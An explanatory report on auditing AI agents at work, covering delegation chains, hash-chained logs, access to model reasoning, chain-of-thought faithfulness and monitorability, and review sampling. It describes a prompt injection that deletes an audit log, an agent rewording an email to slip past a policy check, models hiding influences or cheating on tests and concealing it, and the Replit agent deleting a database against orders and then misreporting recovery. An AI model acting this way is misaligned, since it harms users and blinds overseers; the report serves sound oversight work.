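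An agent's name is also a poor guide to which software was running. A company may change the model or the standing instructions several times while "sales agent 3" keeps its name. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank investigating bad mortgage advice that its chatbot gave months earlier. The bank needs to know which version of the model customers were using, which prompt templates were active, and who had approved the release. Their framework covers how a company builds and deploys a model, but not the steps of an agent's run. The two kinds of record are easy to connect if each log entry includes the agent's version, which an investigator can use to look up the model, prompt templates and release approval.

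### When agents delegate to other agents

Delegation between agents adds links that a log can fail to record. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses a skill, a package of instructions or code from a third party. The skill calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records the call under B's name, but not A's request or how B selected the skill. An investigator could easily blame B for carrying out A's instruction, and would be unable to trace the call back to the worker who started the process.

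Nian and colleagues measure this with attribution completeness, the share of actions for which the log preserves the whole chain from the user to the service. They also count how many links the log preserves on average, which helps show whether incomplete chains are missing one link or nearly all of them. In their assessment, the AEGIS gateway records the agent that made the call and its session, but not the full chain before it. Two of AEGIS's three authors also worked on this assessment, so they had no obvious reason to judge it harshly.

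When one agent delegates a task to another, Bindschaedler and colleagues have the second agent's log entry identify the agent that asked, the exact entry in that agent's log where the request began, and the limits of the permission it passed on. An investigator can then trace the request back through the entries. In a test with simulated incidents, the researchers asked whether another agent had delegated a destructive action. Following the recorded links led directly to the right event. An ordinary log lacked these links, and searching its text for the word "delegation" returned all 13 delegations, only one of which mattered. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions, and because most companies would use something better than a text search.

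The scheme still depends on each agent reporting its links honestly. If A hands its own token to B, and B uses it, the database will attribute B's queries to A. Issuing a new, narrower token for each delegation avoids this. When a delegation crosses from one company to another, each company holds only its own log. The two logs may use different identifiers, and one company may be reluctant to share.

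Delegation can also happen over time. Chan and colleagues point out that a user might stop one agent and start another with the same purpose, inputs and memory. If the agents have separate identifiers, their work would look unrelated, so investigators may need to combine the two logs and treat the second agent as a continuation of the first.

### Agents the employer has not approved

All of these measures depend on the company knowing that the agent exists. When a worker installs an agent without approval, or uses a personal account with an approved product, the company's settings in the agent product do not apply and the agent's calls may not pass through the company's gateways. The remaining places to capture the agent's actions are the worker's device, the company network and the systems on which the agent acts.

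Microsoft recommends collecting network traffic logs partly to find "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Such a log can show that a computer connected to an AI service at a certain time. It may not show whether the worker was asking a chatbot for a recipe or giving an agent access to the customer database, and it doesn't cover a personal phone on a mobile connection. If an unapproved agent emailed a customer from the worker's account, the mail server's entry would look like any other, and the company might learn of the agent only by asking the worker.

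Nobody seems to have a good count of these unapproved agents. The US Census Bureau, which has no commercial interest in the answer, provides a useful hint. It found a gap of five percentage points between the share of firms where workers used AI of any kind and the share that used it in a business function. That gap isn't the share of firms with unapproved agents, because managers may have approved some of the use behind it.

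An employer can avoid giving staff reasons to use unapproved tools, which leave the company with no product log. Staff have such a reason if the approved agent is slow or heavily restricted, or if its logs go straight to their manager.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

Somebody may want to alter log entries, and an agent can also do so unintentionally. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Instructions hidden in the feedback cause it to issue a database command that reads the user table and then deletes the audit log table. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most ordinary agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools or skills can overwrite.

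The first defence is to keep the log where the agent cannot write to it. Shah and Kathrotia require a separate store that only the harness can add to. An administrator with access to the store could still edit the log, but a hash chain makes such edits visible.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with a good method nobody can in practice find other data with a matching hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces codes of 32 bytes whatever the length of the original. In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record's contents and the hash of the record before:

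hash of record *n* = H(hash of record *n* − 1, contents of record *n*)

Here H is the hashing method. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses an agreed starting value. The chain below covers three events from the customer email and uses invented four-character codes instead of real hashes.

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy check blocked draft A | 0000 | 7c1e |
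| 2 | Manager approved draft B | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Mail program sent draft B | b204 | 59fa |

If an administrator changes "blocked" to "allowed" in record 1, an auditor who recomputes that record's hash gets e83d, while record 2 still contains 7c1e. The mismatch shows that someone altered record 1 after the software wrote record 2.

Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain. Record 3 contains b204 as the previous hash, but the record now before it has the hash 7c1e. Swapping two records causes the same kind of mismatch.

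A more careful administrator could change record 1 and then update every later record to match. Record 2 would need e83d as its previous hash, which would change its own hash, say to 40c7. Record 3 would then need 40c7, and its own hash might become 1d66. The three records would be consistent, so an auditor could detect the change only by having kept the original last hash, 59fa, somewhere the administrator could not reach. *aiAuthZ* makes the same point about its own chain and provides a way to copy the latest hash to outside storage.

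Deleting records from the end of the log is even easier. If the administrator deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 remain a valid chain, and it looks as if nobody sent the email. An auditor who holds the hash 59fa will still know that something is missing. This doesn't protect records added since the auditor last saved a hash, so the company should have one saved often.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events, including the last two positions. A plain hash chain exposed the change at every position except the last. When the recorder also sealed each batch of 100 events with a single hash, the log exposed the change at all ten. This assumes the attacker cannot also replace the batch hashes.

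They also tested what happens when an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows a different one to each party in a dispute. Each version was a valid chain, so checking one alone did not reveal the deception. They could expose the second version only by comparing it with hashes that the recorder had already published.

### What remains undetectable

Even a perfect chain cannot reveal an event that never entered it. If the logger ignores failed tool calls, the blocked draft will be absent and every hash will still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do. Shah and Kathrotia also leave open the cases where an agent acts through an unlogged channel or an attacker uses the agent to flood the harness with events. An employer has to look for missing events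 by other means, such as comparing the chain with the mail server's records.

The chain also preserves false entries. If the agent can operate the worker's browser and clicks the approval button itself, the software will record that the worker approved draft B. The chain shows that nobody has changed the entry since, but not whether it was true.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such a log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes itself. The crew may be honest and careful, but a flight recorder is more convincing because another party builds and seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes adding a secure hardware component, vouched for by its manufacturer, to confirm which software wrote the log. This would help if the operator had secretly replaced the logging software, but not with the approval button, since the genuine software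 would record the false click.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist alteration:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the store accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: the software also signs entries or batches with a secret key, and outsiders can check the signatures without relying on the original system.

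Most agents keep plain log files, which are at level 0 in practice. AEGIS, which signs and chains its records, is at level 3. Of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had any cryptographic or similar protection against undetected changes.

The scale is useful for comparing products, but a buyer should also ask who holds the signing keys and the latest hash. A company that keeps its own signing key can rewrite its log and sign the new version, which would still look like level 3. A level 2 log whose latest hash goes to an outside auditor every hour may be better evidence against the company than a level 3 log kept entirely in-house.

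The right level depends on who might dispute the record. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Companies that can agree on a neutral party can have it hold or timestamp the hashes. The researchers recommend a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, only for companies without such an agreement. They estimate that publishing one hash per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They measured the computing work but assumed the fees, which fluctuate.

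### The cost of keeping the evidence

Making a log tamper-evident adds little time or storage to most events. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a plain log took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, while their full recorder took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. The recorder therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, and nearly all the extra storage comes from recording more fields. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the recorder's totals as the amounts it adds. Events that complete a batch take around 30 milliseconds because the recorder then prepares a hash for publication.

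Published delay figures from different systems are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for its hash-chained audit step alone. Yuan and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for AEGIS, about ten thousand times as much, but this covers the whole interception, including the trip to the gateway and the policy checks. Even that is much shorter than a call to a language model, which they put at 1 to 30 seconds, so delay is a poor reason for a company to leave its agent logs unprotected.

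Screenshots take up far more storage than text records, but they matter for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, since a record of a click's coordinates means little without the image. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 text records take up about 51 megabytes. Adding a 500-kilobyte screenshot to each record would take another 50 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. Actual sizes depend on the screen and the compression, but the difference will be large in any case. The images may also show whatever else the worker had open.

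A company can save space by storing the hash of every screenshot and keeping only some of the images. Shah and Kathrotia suggest logging the hash together with the regions the software identified on the screen. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a surviving image is the original, but nobody can reconstruct a deleted image from it. The company therefore has to decide in advance which images it will need, and the screen on which a person approves an action is a strong candidate. A text record is often enough, however. Bindschaedler and colleagues include the approval prompt in each approval record, which would help show whether the person who approved the second draft of the customer email knew about the first.

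## Recording the agent's reasoning

A complete log of tool calls would show that the agent reworded the customer email after the policy check blocked it, but not why. An investigator will naturally look for the reason in the agent's own words. People use the word "reasoning" for three different texts, which differ a good deal in their value as evidence:

- The raw chain of thought is what the model writes before a tool call or an answer. Everything the model writes next depends partly on this text, so it can affect the action that follows.
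- A reasoning summary is a shorter version that the model's provider produces from the raw chain of thought.
- An after-the-fact explanation is the agent's reply when somebody asks why it did something. The model writes it after the action, so it can't have influenced the action.

A log may store any of these in a field named "thinking" or "reasoning". An employer should label each entry with the kind of text it contains, because an investigator may be unable to tell the kinds apart later.

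### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give their customers

Business customers who use these three companies' hosted models do not normally get the raw chain of thought. They can get a summary if they ask for one, and an encrypted copy of the reasoning that they can store but not read.

Anthropic's *Thinking* is the most explicit: "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Customers can instead get a summary written by a different model. On newer Claude models the summary is off by default, and the customer receives an empty field next to a long encrypted string called a signature. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs on his own computer to read the agent's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature and no text. Anthropic also returns some passages of reasoning only in encrypted form, for safety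 reasons.

Anthropic used to give customers more access to Claude's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full, and in October 2025 Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still told customers who "in rare cases" needed the full text from Claude 4 models to contact the sales team. An employer with a strong need for the full text could ask whether that offer still stands.

A June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement. OpenAI does not expose the raw text, supplies a summary only on request, and may require a company to verify its identity first. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that only summaries are shown for safety reasons. This documentation predates GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship. However, Vercel, which routes requests to many companies' models, describes the same summary option in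 a guide that uses Astra as its example.

According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models return only the final output by default. Customers can turn on summaries of the model's reasoning, but a summary may be empty if the request was simple. The encrypted signature is always present, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes the signature the same way for business customers.

| Provider | Raw chain of thought | Readable summary | Encrypted reasoning |
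|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withheld | Off by default on newer models | In the signature |
| OpenAI | Withheld for hosted models | Off by default | On request |
| Google | Withheld | Off by default | Always present |

An employer that keeps the default settings will have little or no readable reasoning from current models. Turning on message capture in the logging software does not help if the provider never sent the reasoning.

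An empty summary field does not show that the model acted without reasoning, even when summaries are switched on. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, the developer JD42 reported that a summary setting had stopped returning any text. In an older thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply describing OpenAI's internal position called missing summaries expected behaviour for the o3 model under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools, as agents' requests nearly always do.

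OpenAI and Google both report the number of reasoning tokens, so an employer can check whether a model reasoned even when the summary of its reasoning is empty. In an example from OpenAI, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. A count like that beside an empty summary means the model reasoned but the employer did not receive the text. A count of zero means the model probably did not reason.

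Some newer Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls. Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching the agent and distinguishes them from reasoning. But when summaries are switched on, both appear in the same kind of field and look alike. An investigator who finds "Removed the account details, sending now" may be reading a status update for the worker rather than the agent's reasoning.

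A company that needs the raw text can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full reasoning from OpenAI's open-weight models and confirms that the company's hosted models don't offer this. Providers also make exceptions for some outsiders. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raw reasoning from its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and investigators read agents' raw reasoning after the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A customer with a complaint about one email can't count on similar access.

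### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports the factors that actually influenced the answer. Nobody can establish this just by reading it, because an omitted factor leaves no visible gap. The usual test is to plant a factor and measure its effect. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this as follows:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
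2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by the hint for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it for 70 of them, the rate is 70%.

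*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) illustrates a failure in which a hint in the prompt changes the answer but barely changes the written reasoning. The paper distinguishes between the prompt's effect on the answer through the reasoning and its direct effect on the answer. A log of the reasoning does not capture the direct effect.

A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) makes this less likely by using only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so a random guess is unlikely to match the hinted answer.

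The best-known result comes from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted six kinds of hint in questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. According to Young's account of the findings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not more likely to be complete. Both models are now old, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

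Young's own study tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. A written hint changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not consistently higher for larger models.

These figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the difference. When he applied a different classifier to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. An employer should not take any of these percentages as the error rate of its own agent's reasoning.

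How often the reasoning acknowledged an influential hint also depended on the kind of hint. It acknowledged 79.4% of those presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents at work behave similarly, their reasoning may be most likely to omit ordinary influences, such as a preference noted in a customer's file.

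Young also compared the reasoning with the final reply. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An employer that stores only the agent's replies may therefore miss influences that were clear in the reasoning.

### When the influence comes from a file or an email

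Much of the information an agent uses at work, such as the customer records in the email case, comes from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether a model's reasoning is less complete when the influence on it comes from a tool.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a model had to give an opinion, for example on a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They then added a clue to the user's own preference, such as that the user was conservative. The clue was a profile, an email chain, Slack messages, personal notes or browser history. The same text appeared in the user's message in some versions and in a tool's output in others. Some clues summarised the preference, while others required the model to infer it from raw material.

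The researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue. Suppose 100 prompts contain a clue, 50 answers follow it, and the reasoning records the decision in 30 of those 50. The rate of recorded decisions is 60%, and in 20 of the 100 cases the model followed the preference without recording the decision.

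All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and not simply because that material was harder to understand. Every model's reasoning was least complete when raw material came through a tool, as a customer record does.

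The set-up differs from office work in that the questions were about opinions and the researchers inserted the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it. The exact rates depend on the model that judged the texts, although a second judge reproduced the main findings.

Gema and colleagues also gave the transcripts to a reviewer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to score how far each answer was tailored to the user. Given one transcript in which the model had followed the preference and one in which it had not, the reviewer ranked them correctly 71% to 73% of the time (chance is 50%). For clues in the user's message, adding the reasoning to the context and answer improved this by only one or two percentage points. For clues from tools, the researchers could not distinguish the improvement from zero. The reasoning improved the results of a weaker reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, by two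 to three points in every condition.

Gema and colleagues tried to make agents' reasoning more complete with a standing instruction to attribute each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in completeness between clues from tools and clues in user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less complete about clues in the user's message. The instruction reduced unrecorded influence from tools in GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models. An employer could try the same instruction, but should test it on its own agent before relying on it.

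### The case for reading it anyway

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help with monitoring without showing everything that happens inside the model, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that matters. Researchers call this weaker property monitorability.

The main argument for monitorability is that a model usually has to write down intermediate results to solve a long problem, because it can do only a limited amount of work before it produces each token. The planted hints in the usual test don't require intermediate results, so a model can choose C because a professor said C without writing anything about the hint.

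Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR made this case in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025). They made the clues harder to use, so that a model had to work something out before a clue could help. The model's written reasoning then nearly always showed the steps. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reviewers who saw the chain of thought detected much more than those who saw only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

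When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model cheated on test tasks more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness, and it sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since more dangerous tendencies would then probably come to light too. It gave part of the credit to OpenAI's policy of not training the model against its chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

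METR's reassurance has limits. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The two groups of studies are compatible because they support different inferences. The hint tests show that a factor can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning. So if the reasoning doesn't mention a note in the customer's file, an investigator can't conclude that the agent ignored it. The monitorability studies show that written reasoning often reveals what a model is doing, especially when the task is hard. If the reasoning describes a plan to split customer data across several emails, an investigator should look for those emails. If the agent did carry out a complicated scheme, a complete raw chain of thought would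 probably contain some sign of it.

Rewording one sentence to get past a policy check is simple enough that a model could do it with little or no written reasoning. So in the email case, a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it would be weak evidence that the agent acted properly.

Most employers also see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. The hint tests by Young and by Gema and colleagues used open-weight models with readable reasoning, and METR had raw reasoning from OpenAI. Customers of hosted models get a summary. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they could still omit an idea that looks minor and that an investigator later needs.

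### Why the value of reasoning can change between models

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* said that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's more detailed report called the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. By contrast, *GPT 5.5*, Zvi's commentary on that earlier model's safety report, described the model's monitorability as mostly similar to that of past models.

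OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. An employer that switches its agent from Sol to Astra may therefore find that the agent behaves better but its reasoning is less informative. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond examining the chain of thought.

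Future designs could make reasoning even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported on Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same internal layers repeatedly. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Some reasoning may already be missing from the text. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on that model, lists this as its first concern.

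A model update can therefore make an employer's reasoning log more or less useful, even if the log's format stays the same. Each log entry should already include the model version, which an investigator can use to determine which evidence about monitorability applies.

### Asking the agent afterwards

If someone reopens an old session after a complaint and asks the agent why it sent an email, the model generates a new explanation and may no longer have its earlier reasoning. OpenAI says it discards its models' reasoning tokens after each turn of a conversation. A model asked the next day would have to use the request, the tool calls and the drafts to infer why it sent the email, much as a human investigator would.

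Newer Claude models can keep earlier reasoning if the harness sends it back, but switching models can remove it. For example, Anthropic notes that switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the reasoning from earlier turns. Several newer Claude models may also refuse to set out their internal reasoning in a reply.

An agent's account can be wrong, as a well-known case from July 2025 shows. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He wrote on social media that the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. He said it then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and said that the company had backups.

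The agent was right that it had deleted the database. But if Lemkin had believed the rest of its account, he might have given up on data he could recover. The claim about the rollback was at least easy to test. The agent also said it had panicked, which a log of tool calls could not confirm or refute.

An explanation the agent gives afterward can still save an investigator time by suggesting where to look. If the agent says it removed an account number before the second attempt, the investigator can compare the two drafts and use them, rather than the agent's reply, as evidence.

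### "The user will want this sent quickly"

Suppose the log of the customer email contains this line between the blocked attempt and the second draft. The line seems to show that the agent was in a hurry, so it reworded the email instead of returning the task to the worker.

What the line shows depends first on its source. In a raw chain of thought, it shows that the model wrote these words before the second attempt and that they were part of the text from which it produced the next step. In a summary, it shows only that the summarising model produced it as an account of a longer passage, which might have continued "but the check blocked the draft, so I should ask first". In a progress update, it is something the agent wrote for the worker to read. In a reply given the next day, it is only a guess at the motive.

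Even the raw text does not prove that urgency caused the retry. The agent might have retried after any block, urgent or not. It might also have been influenced by something missing from the recorded reasoning, such as an instruction in the customer's file.

An employer can test the effect of urgency with a version of the hint test, running the task twenty times with a request for a quick reply in the customer's file and twenty times without it. The runs could use invented data and a mail program that sends nothing. If the agent retries after a block in 15 runs with the request and 4 without, urgency clearly affects this agent. If the summaries rarely mention the request, the employer also learns that they often leave out something that affected the agent. The experiment shows how the agent tends to behave but cannot establish what happened in the original run.

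A line that described a specific method would be much stronger evidence than the line about urgency, because an investigator could look for that method in the second draft. For example, the agent might write, "The check looks for account numbers, so I'll write the number out in words." If the second draft has the number in words, the draft and the reasoning support each other, and the draft alone would show that the disclosure got past the check.

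It is also a claim about the worker, who may never have asked for speed. An investigator should check the original request before accepting the claim. If the worker wrote "no rush", the claim came from somewhere else or had no basis, and nobody should blame the worker for hurrying the agent.

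## Checking live activity and sampling past runs

A log is useful only if a person or a program checks it. An employer has to choose whether to check before an action, during the run or after the run, and whether a fixed rule, a reviewer model or a person does the checking. Few employers can make the same choices for every action, because a check that makes sense for a payment would be too slow for a file look-up.

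### Before, during or after the action

Only a check that runs before an action can prevent it. In the customer email case, the policy check stopped the first draft before it left the company. But every action has to wait for the check, usually for milliseconds if a gateway does it, and possibly all afternoon if a person does. Every false alarm also interrupts somebody's work.

An alert during the run lets the action go ahead but gives someone a chance to stop what comes next. It is useful against harm that builds up over many steps. If an agent writing to one customer has already opened ten customers' files, an alert could let the security team stop it before it opens another thirty. An alert is much less useful when the harm comes from a single step, such as sending an email.

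Someone who reviews the run afterwards has the most evidence. The reviewer can read the run from start to finish, may know about a complaint, and can compare the run with others. Nian and colleagues note that an auditor can also combine surviving records from several systems.

A later review also can't undo what the agent did. By the time somebody examines the trace, the recipient has read the customer email. The company can apologise and stop the agent from doing the same thing tomorrow, but it can't take back the disclosure. If the agent had instead deleted a file that the company had backed up, a review the next morning might be soon enough.

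It therefore makes sense to sort an agent's actions by whether the company can reverse them. Outgoing emails, payments and permanent deletions need to be checked beforehand. Drafts and edits to files with version history can usually be checked afterward.

A company can also delay an agent's action so that there is time to cancel it. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding an agent's external actions for review reduced irreversible mistakes. If the mail program held every email from an agent for ten minutes, a reviewer model could read the whole run, including the blocked draft, before any email left the company.

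### Rules, reviewer models and people

A fixed rule takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can inspect it. But it covers only the faults its author anticipated. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a checker with eight rules on things such as the order of steps, the amounts involved and whether the agent's values had a source. The checker caught every fault of four types and no faults of two other types.

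The researchers later wrote another rule for one of the missed fault types, using the wrong tool. It caught all 50 such faults and raised no false alarms on the test's clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 other agent runs that the original checker had passed. The rule required steps in a set order, and an agent can often do a task properly in a different order.

A reviewer model can assess things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether an email discloses more than the customer asked for. Each check requires a model call, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that instructions hidden in the text can influence the reviewer. They describe a compromise in which the model only extracts facts, such as the recipient and the type of data, and a fixed rule decides whether to allow the action.

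People can weigh the circumstances and take responsibility for a decision, but their time is expensive. Many companies will therefore want cheaper checks to select what people review.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this kind of selection. A language model checked either every action an agent took or only the actions that simple rules picked out. The rules cut checks per run by about 71%, reduced the tokens used from 47,800 to 14,600, and lowered the number of false alarms.

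When the rules selected which actions to check, the model missed ten unsafe runs that it caught when it checked everything. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that triggered detection in the full check, such as a click in a browser. In the other five, the model checked the relevant actions but judged them more mildly or found too few of them suspicious to flag the run.

### Why most alerts are false

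Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and five of them go seriously wrong. A detector flags 80% of the bad runs and only 1% of the good ones, which sounds accurate. On an average day it produces:

- 80% of 5 bad runs = 4 true alerts
- 1% of 9,995 good runs = about 100 false alarms

A reviewer has to read about 104 alerts, and fewer than 4% of them point to bad runs. At ten minutes each, this takes over 17 hours, more than two working days for one person. The detector also misses one bad run.

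This happens because good runs outnumber bad runs by about 2,000 to 1. Even a small error rate on good runs therefore produces far more alerts than the bad runs do. The table below shows the daily averages for several detectors and for a random sample.

| Method | Runs to read | Bad runs among them | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, with 1% false alarms | 104 | 4 | 17 hours |
| Catches 95%, with 1% false alarms | 105 | 4.75 | 17 hours |
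| Catches 80%, with 0.1% false alarms | 14 | 4 | 2 hours |
| Catches 80%, with 20% false alarms | 2,003 | 4 | 334 hours |
| Random sample of 200 runs | 200 | 0.1 | 33 hours |

Raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% finds less than one extra bad run a day, while cutting false alarms by 90% saves 15 hours of reading. Overall accuracy is useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.95% of runs.

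A buyer should also ask whether a vendor's false-alarm rate is per run or per action. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls, and each run contains 20, about 18% of harmless runs will trigger at least one alert (assuming the errors are independent). At 10,000 harmless runs a day, that's about 1,800 wrongly flagged runs, compared with 100 if the 1% rate were per run.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity determines how many false alarms an organisation can accept. One person who reads for six hours a day can handle 36 alerts. If four of them are real, the organisation can accept 32 false alarms, a rate of about 0.3%, and should set the detector's threshold accordingly.

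Some detectors have no suitable threshold. Suppose a reviewer model scores each run from 1 to 10 and gives 1% of good runs a 10. If the company flags only the tens, it still gets 100 false alarms a day, and the only stricter setting is to flag nothing. Before it buys a detector, the company can check for this problem by testing it on a few thousand ordinary runs.

False alarms are more disruptive when the detector blocks actions. A false alarm in later review wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, but a live block also stops a worker's task. At the 29.3% false-alarm rate that Kekatos and colleagues found when they replayed rules on incomplete logs, the detector would interrupt more than 2,900 good runs a day, and staff would soon demand that it be switched off.

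### What a random sample can show

The company could instead have people read 200 runs chosen at random each day. Each bad run then has a 2% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all five is about 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so it will contain a bad run on slightly fewer than one day in ten.

Finding no bad runs in the sample is weak evidence that there are few of them. If the true share of bad runs is *p*, the chance that 200 random runs are all good is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

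(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/200 = 1.5%

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* random checks with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Here the bound works out to 150 bad runs a day. A manager may truthfully report that "we checked 200 runs and found no problems," but that result is compatible with thirty times as many bad runs as there really are.

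Samples from successive days can be combined. After 30 days the company would have read 6,000 runs, and if all of them were good, the upper bound on the rate of bad runs would fall to 0.05%, or five a day. If there were actually five bad runs a day, the company should expect to find about three in the month's sample. The reading would take 1,000 hours, and a new model or a new kind of task could change the rate partway through.

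The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every bad run. If they notice only half, the upper bound for a sample of 200 doubles to 3%.

Random samples are much better for common problems. If agents quoted the wrong price in 5% of runs, a sample of 200 would contain about ten examples. Someone reading randomly chosen runs may also find a kind of fault that nobody thought to write a detector for.

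For rare harms, it is better to sample the runs where they are most likely. If 2,000 of the 10,000 runs send something outside the company, and all five bad runs are among them, a random sample of 200 from that group has a 41% chance of containing at least one bad run. The company could also read every run in which an agent retried after a block, which would include the run with the customer email.

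### How much reviewer models miss

The 80% detection rate in the example is optimistic for some kinds of fault. One common fault is false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task it has not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared two ways of finding such runs in the tau2-bench benchmark. One used a reviewer model, the now fairly old Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other used a simple statistical program that works from the words in the run.

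Each method ranked the runs by how suspicious they looked. The statistical program's top 10% contained 72% of all the false successes, while the reviewer model's contained 13%. A random 10% of the runs would have contained about 10%, so the reviewer model was barely better than chance. The two methods found partly different cases, which is a reason to use both.

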